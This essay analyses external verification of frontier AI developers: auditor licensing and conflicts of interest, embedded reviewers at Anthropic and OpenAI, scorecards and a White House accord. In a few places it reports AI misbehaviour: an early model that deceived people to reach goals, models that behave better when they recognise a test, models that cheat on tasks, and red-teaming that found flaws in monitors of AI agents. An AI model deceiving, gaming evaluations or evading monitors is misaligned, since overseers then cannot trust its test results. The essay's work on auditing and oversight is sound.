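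The IVO would have judged whether the developer's framework and safeguards were good enough, which the bill defined as mitigating catastrophic risk so well that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Suppose a model will bring benefits of $50 billion and could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The model passes if the IVO puts the chance of disaster at 1%, for an expected harm of $10 billion, but fails if the IVO puts it at 10%, for an expected harm of $100 billion. Nobody has a record of such disasters, so two honest and competent IVOs could easily differ by that much, and the developer could hire the more optimistic one. The IVO's question is much more useful than the one Illinois auditors will answer, but it gives a lenient reviewer far more discretion.

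At least every six months, the IVO would have sent its report to the developer and a Commerce Department official at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would then have had 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO another seven to say whether that response was adequate. If the IVO decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have had seven days to report this. The public would have seen a redacted version, but federal officials could have demanded the full report and its supporting material.

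The bill itself would not have obliged a developer to follow the IVO's recommendations, though it required the department to write rules on when corrections become mandatory. But if an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have had 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could have suspended or restricted the model's development, release or internal use. A first order could have lasted up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days, with renewals. A developer that disobeyed could have been fined up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could have led to up to ten years in prison. For the model in the Illinois example, a fine of $10 million a day would cancel out all the revenue from staying on sale.

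The Secretary could have acted without a referral or declined to act on one. By contrast, when an agency downgrades a bond, an insurer's capital requirement rises automatically. Because an official would decide whether to stop the model, an IVO should be less afraid of giving a damaging verdict than Moody's had reason to be with Enron. But the developer could concentrate its lobbying on one politician.

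The July text would also have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in several areas, including outside audits of how they manage catastrophic risk. That would probably have ended the Illinois audit before it began. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three bills before Congress in December overrides stronger state laws. The other two are the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, since developers would need approval before releasing a model. Developers also face a White House deadline of 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors under a voluntary accord.

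Anthropic had circulated a weaker proposal in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. The proposal would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, The Next Web reported, and would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop a model first, and a court would review the final order afterwards. The timing of court review matters if a danger is days away, though it also determines who bears the losses from a false alarm.

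### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union gives outside evaluation a softer legal role. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks agree to have qualified outside evaluators test those models, in addition to running their own tests.

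The code makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer may lose little if they stay scarce. The developer itself decides whether the risk is acceptable, taking the evaluators' results into account. A bad result doesn't block the model by itself, but a signatory that ignored one would have to explain why to the EU's regulators.

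### Who chooses and pays the verifier

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the policy writer Dean Ball have both argued for systems in which private verifiers do most of the supervising. Under Hadfield's proposal, called regulatory markets, developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to account. Advocates argue that legislators and officials understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that rules written in advance soon go out of date. Verifiers that compete for business, they say, can hire better specialists and revise their methods faster than government can.

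Weil accepts this account of government but thinks competition among verifiers would lower standards. Developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers. A verifier that needs repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer that shops around will find a lenient one, much as issuers of mortgage securities found lenient rating agencies before 2008.

Both the Illinois law and the July bill try to prevent this by barring the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other and by barring fees that depend on the audit's result. The developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. An auditor with a fixed fee of $3 million receives the full amount even if its report is harsh, but may receive nothing the year after.

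Supporters of IVOs rely on licensing to deal with this pressure. The July bill would have required applicants to show that they were independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding sources. The department would have had to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem, recommended an adequate correction and could show that the developer had failed to make it. IVOs would therefore have had good reason to document the problems they found.

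Whether the threat of revocation is strong enough depends partly on how many clients an IVO has. Suppose each client is worth the same amount, V, and an IVO has n of them. A strict verdict will make a client leave with probability s. A lenient verdict keeps the client, but with probability q the regulator discovers it and revokes the licence, which costs the IVO all its clients. Strictness pays when

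q × n × V > s × V, or q > s / n

If s is 80%, an IVO with four clients should be strict once the chance of discovery passes 20%, but an IVO with one client should be strict only if that chance passes 80%, because it risks losing the same client either way. Moody's had about 20,000 issuers, but probably fewer than ten companies would meet the bill's thresholds for the largest developers. If several IVOs split those companies, each would have one or two clients, so more competition among IVOs would make revocation a weaker threat.

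Revocation would also be difficult for the regulator. If only three IVOs had the staff to assess the largest developers, closing one would leave its clients without the assessment the law required. Officials might hesitate, much as a rating agency hesitates to issue a downgrade that could bankrupt the borrower.

Weil's own reply to the licensing argument is that keeping verifiers honest takes a public body with the expertise to second-guess their technical judgments and the ability to withstand pressure from powerful companies. If the government could create such a body, Weil argues, there would be much less reason to use private verifiers.

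That goes a bit too far, because checking a sample of someone's work takes fewer experts than doing all of it. The July bill would have let the department order an extra assessment to see whether a finding could be reproduced. It also provided for expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licences, and for annual reports to Congress on whether IVOs were independent of the industry. But the history of credit ratings supports Weil's broader worry, since state insurance regulators relied for decades on ratings that they had no effective power to challenge. Bonds default often enough to expose a careless rating agency eventually, but an IVO that badly underestimated the risk of a once-in-a-century disaster could operate for its whole existence without the error being exposed.

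The July bill would also have removed one possible check on leniency. People harmed in a catastrophe could not have sued a licensed IVO that had assessed the model unless they could prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that its wilful misconduct had caused a death or serious injury. Full liability, however, might have left nobody willing to do the work. When Dodd-Frank made rating agencies liable as experts for ratings in bond prospectuses, the agencies refused to let issuers print their ratings there. A firm earning $3 million a year could hardly risk a claim for billions, and it couldn't pay one. A limited penalty, such as repaying several years of fees after a negligent assessment, would have been easier to bear and would still have given the IVO a financial reason not to be lenient.

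Weil would rather have insurers do the reviews, by requiring developers to buy liability cover. An insurer that passed a dangerous model would then have to pay for the damage. Supporters of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories as a trusted private certifier, but Weil replies that it earned this trust while working for fire insurers, who paid for its mistakes. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but Weil thinks the system still works because a toaster's buyers are usually the people it might burn, so they want a reliable safety mark. An AI model that attacks a company's computers may not harm its own users, who then have little reason to demand a strict reviewer.

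This explains well why a certifier paid by manufacturers can be reliable for toasters but unreliable for frontier AI. It is a weaker argument for using insurers against the risks covered by the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, which deal only with catastrophes. Weil concedes that in the worst catastrophes an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. For such risks, Weil wants insurers to disclose their assessments and be held accountable for false ones, with targeted public oversight of risks that premiums don't reflect. Government officials would have to understand those assessments, so the insurance plan needs some of the same expertise that Weil doubts the state can find.

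The government could also address the conflict of interest by choosing the verifier itself and charging the developer. State insurance regulators did something similar when they hired PIMCO and BlackRock to assess mortgage securities. Officials would still need to know enough to pick a competent verifier, and they might pick a cheap or well-connected one. But the developer could no longer dismiss a reviewer for being strict. Illinois already has a way to pay for this, because the Act makes large developers share the cost of administering it. However, it leaves each developer to hire its own auditor.

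## AI reviewers without legal backing

Illinois's required audits don't begin until 2028. For now, outside reviewers work inside Anthropic and OpenAI at the companies' invitation. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access" and said Anthropic would do so without waiting for the others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made a similar pledge. By the end of November both companies had signed up reviewers, but on quite different terms.

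### What developers can keep out of print

Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk staff, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). The report compares the researchers to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

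OpenAI's four assessors have narrower assignments. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce set out its terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which makes a comparison possible:

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models and tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
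| What the developer can remove | Information in narrow categories | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Results it can block | None | Any about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Reviewer's right to discuss removals | Yes, including whether they were justified | Yes, if they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI's general protocols for assessors, described in its announcement, include disclosure periods before publication, and OpenAI can ask for a delay. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full report.

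The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and that testing only the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face. If Transluce found a similar problem in an internal model, the board committee would learn of it but the public would not.

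Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. AI safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme falls far short of what Altman promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but praises the choice of assessors. Some of these assessors will see more than Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study training, testing and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits on its work.

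Developers have good reason to be cautious, because someone could also steal their secrets from a reviewer's computers. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. The risk of theft is a good reason to make reviewers work on site with company equipment, as both developers do, but a weaker reason to stop them from reporting a danger in general terms.

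### A conclusion without its evidence

METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows how such access informs readers and how redaction limits what they learn. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

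In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version of the same report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but it would have been just as accurate for a figure of 1.2. Only someone with access to the private report could have pointed this out.

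Readers have to take much of the rest on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, which it said could help other developers move faster. According to METR, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, a much broader right than the narrow categories it announced in October would allow. METR had started work in August, so it may have agreed to older terms. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, which an edited report alone would not have shown.

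### What a reviewer can claim

A verdict based on two days of testing can be worded as confidently as one based on a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell them apart. At the lower levels, the reviewer relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, the reviewer relies less on the company and examines the whole organisation, including its security, internal use of models and decision-making. Only at the fourth level could a reviewer rule out that the company had deceived it in some important way.

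When the paper appeared in January 2026, the best existing reviews were at level 1. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading companies. Nobody can yet carry out a review at level 3 or 4.

Transluce's six-week pilot seems closest to level 1, since OpenAI chooses most of what Transluce sees. METR's work at Anthropic looks more like level 2, because METR's staff can question employees and use internal tools. But neither reviewer could certify that a developer had hidden nothing. METR could find that the evidence it saw supports a conclusion, but a reader who wants to know whether the company is safe has to assume that METR saw everything relevant.

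Models can undermine a test too, by behaving better when they recognise one. Suppose a reviewer runs 300 tests and sees no misconduct. If the tests represent ordinary use, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves less than about 1% of the time, because

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the model recognised 270 of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 30 are informative, and the upper limit is about 10%. A reviewer who can read the model's reasoning, as Transluce can at OpenAI, is more likely to notice this, though a model's written reasoning may not include everything that influences it.

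Verdicts also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A developer can release several new models in the time a reviewer takes to write up one, so this rule would leave many companies without a valid verdict for much of the year. Having no valid verdict would still be more honest than citing a review of a model that has since been replaced.

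Employees of METR, Apollo and Transluce contributed to the paper, so reviewers helped define what a good review is and argue for more reviews, a conclusion in which they have an interest. However, their own current work is weak by the paper's levels, which makes the scheme more credible.

### Reviewers who depend on access

Neither METR nor Transluce is taking a fee for this work. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs. METR raised about $71 million in commitments from other sources in the six months to August 2026, so a developer that dislikes its findings can't threaten its ability to pay staff. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest in credit ratings.

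An AI developer can still refuse to let the reviewer back in, which a bank can't do to its examiners. Gyges (2026) makes this a central objection to Amodei's plan in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, since Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and isn't independent enough. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those companies' staff. An accountant with close personal ties to a client would have to step aside.

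METR's published record is evidence against part of this criticism. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of AI speeding up AI research and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, a staff survey was too small and too vaguely worded to show much about the overall risk. Three months later, Anthropic invited METR in with better access than before. The harsh review didn't end the relationship, and Anthropic may have valued the credibility that came from it.

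But METR had criticised an argument, not demanded that Anthropic withdraw a product. Anthropic could accept the criticism without losing much, perhaps by writing a better report. A finding that delayed a profitable model by three months would be harder to accept, and METR has not published one about Anthropic. The Moody's committee that voted to downgrade Enron faced that kind of decision, and bankers telephoned the next morning.

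Earlier arrangements gave developers even more control. Companies gave METR their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote each company a private report, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. Companies could also withdraw at any time. If five companies joined and the two with the worst private reports left, the public report would accurately describe the three safest companies, but readers might mistake it for a description of the whole industry.

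### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, either publicly or inside the company. Anthropic had let Apollo test that version for signs of deception. The model deceived people more often than any model Apollo had studied before in situations where doing so would help it reach a goal.

Anthropic printed the advice in the system card, the safety report it published with the release in May 2025, and released a later version of the model. According to the system card, early versions were far too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever configured them, and Anthropic had since largely corrected this. Many of Apollo's tests instructed the model to pursue a goal at all costs, so excessive obedience could account for much of what Apollo saw.

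Anthropic therefore did what Apollo recommended, but probably not because of the recommendation. According to the system card, Anthropic's own testers had seen much the same behaviour in similarly early versions and were already tracking the underlying problem. Apollo also tested an unfinished version that Anthropic might never have released. If Anthropic was already 95% likely to fix the problem, Apollo's advice could have raised that chance by at most five percentage points. The advice was still useful as confirmation, since an outside team had reached a similar finding with its own tests.

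It is less clear how well the correction worked. Anthropic acknowledged that it didn't know how far Apollo's findings applied to later versions, and the obvious way to find out was to repeat the tests on the final model. Apollo has since moved in that direction. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes a July 2026 assessment that compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with pre-release versions of the model.

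Nobody can show that a verdict caused a change without a record of what the developer planned before hearing it. METR's review of OpenAI's methods for assessing the risks of gpt-oss, its openly downloadable models, is a partial example. In October 2025 METR published its recommendations together with OpenAI's follow-up, so readers can compare the advice with the response.

Developers will act on some advice without outside pressure. In 2026 METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. A company that wants its monitoring to work has good reason to fix such flaws. Advice alone works best when the fix takes little money or effort and the developer and reviewer want the same thing.

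### Public scorecards

Outsiders can compile a scorecard without a developer's invitation, because they can use public information and test public models. The best-known example is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of AI. The institute asks experts to grade developers and sends the companies a questionnaire. Future of Life Institute (2025) published OpenAI's answers. The company named METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs among the outside testers of its o3 model and said they had received both early and near-final versions.

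Companies have improved after receiving low grades. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta an F in its first AI Safety Index, in December 2024. Meta published a policy on managing severe risks from its models in February 2025, and the institute raised Meta's grade to a D that July.

The low grade probably had little to do with the new policy. In May 2024, seven months before the first index, Meta and 15 other companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies by the time of a summit in Paris in February 2025. METR's list of these policies, dated that month, also includes Amazon, Microsoft and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, none of which the institute had graded. Zhipu, a Chinese developer that made the Seoul promise and received a D, is not on the list. The promised deadline explains the timing much better than the grade does, although a bad grade may have made missing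 the deadline more embarrassing.

Scores can also improve by chance. Suppose two models each cheat on 10% of tasks, and a tester runs each of them 100 times. The standard error is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 3 percentage points

so one model might easily score 14% and the other 7%. In the next round both will probably score closer to 10%. The first developer will seem to have responded to criticism and the second to have become careless, though neither has changed anything.

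The security company Gray Swan began publishing a tracker of such behaviour only in early December 2026, so developers have had no time to respond. Repeated tests of behaviour should eventually be better evidence than grades for policies, because publishing a document doesn't make an agent more honest. But developers may train their models on similar scenarios and improve their scores more than the behaviour itself. Using new, unpublished scenarios in each round would help reveal this.

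No known loan agreement, insurance policy or law cites either scorecard, so their influence has to come mainly from customers, employees and embarrassment. If a bad grade costs a developer 0.1% of its $20 billion in annual revenue, it loses $20 million a year. That is plenty to make it answer a questionnaire or publish a policy, but too little to make it delay a model that earns $10 million a day by even a week. Scorecards are therefore likely to affect what companies disclose more than when they release models.

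### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI business, signed a two-page accord. In it, the companies promised the government outside review and agreed that developers should have four layers of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists these as internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

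The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. They agreed on several, but many of the terms that would determine the value of an audit are still open:

| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| When must each company hire an auditor? | By 31 December 2026 |
| When must the auditor finish? | No date |
| What must the auditor assess? | Whether the company's controls work, with no set depth or access |
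| Against what standard? | No common one; each company must have its own minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Who receives the results? | The board committee, with no promise of publication |
| What happens if a company misses a date? | No penalty |

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) confirms that there is no penalty for being late. The order of the dates is also awkward, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for the controls under review. A good auditor could use that month to argue for stricter standards, but a company could also sign a contract for a narrow review and write standards it already meets.

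Even the promised board meeting is tentative. Each company "will aim to" have an independent committee review its compliance by 31 January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The hiring deadline may require little of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access, and said it was also working with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, which studies biological risks. OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling the accord, and Mowshowitz considers this plausible. If a six-week pilot is enough, the other four companies could meet the deadline without letting anyone examine much.

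Several things could still give these audits force, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers and has often done so when they broke public promises about privacy. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman helps to lead the task force. A company that announced an independent audit and never commissioned one would be taking a legal risk. The FTC would have a much weaker case against a company that commissioned a superficial audit, because the accord never defined a good one.

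The board committee may matter more than its cautious wording suggests, because directors who have a written warning from an auditor can no longer say they didn't know about the problem. In the US, shareholders can sue directors who consciously ignore serious warnings. These cases are hard to win, but directors generally dislike being sued, so even an unpublished report can put pressure on them.

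Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence. Suppose a developer sells $300 million of services a year to federal agencies, and a bad audit would give it a 20% chance of losing those sales. Ignoring the auditor would then cost it an expected $60 million a year, and Congress wouldn't have to pass a law. Under the accord, though, the developer chooses its own auditor and could look for a lenient one.

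The accord says its measures may eventually belong in law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering making them law. The task force has taken a firmer tone than the accord. In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has not said what it would do to a company whose auditor reports that the controls don't work.
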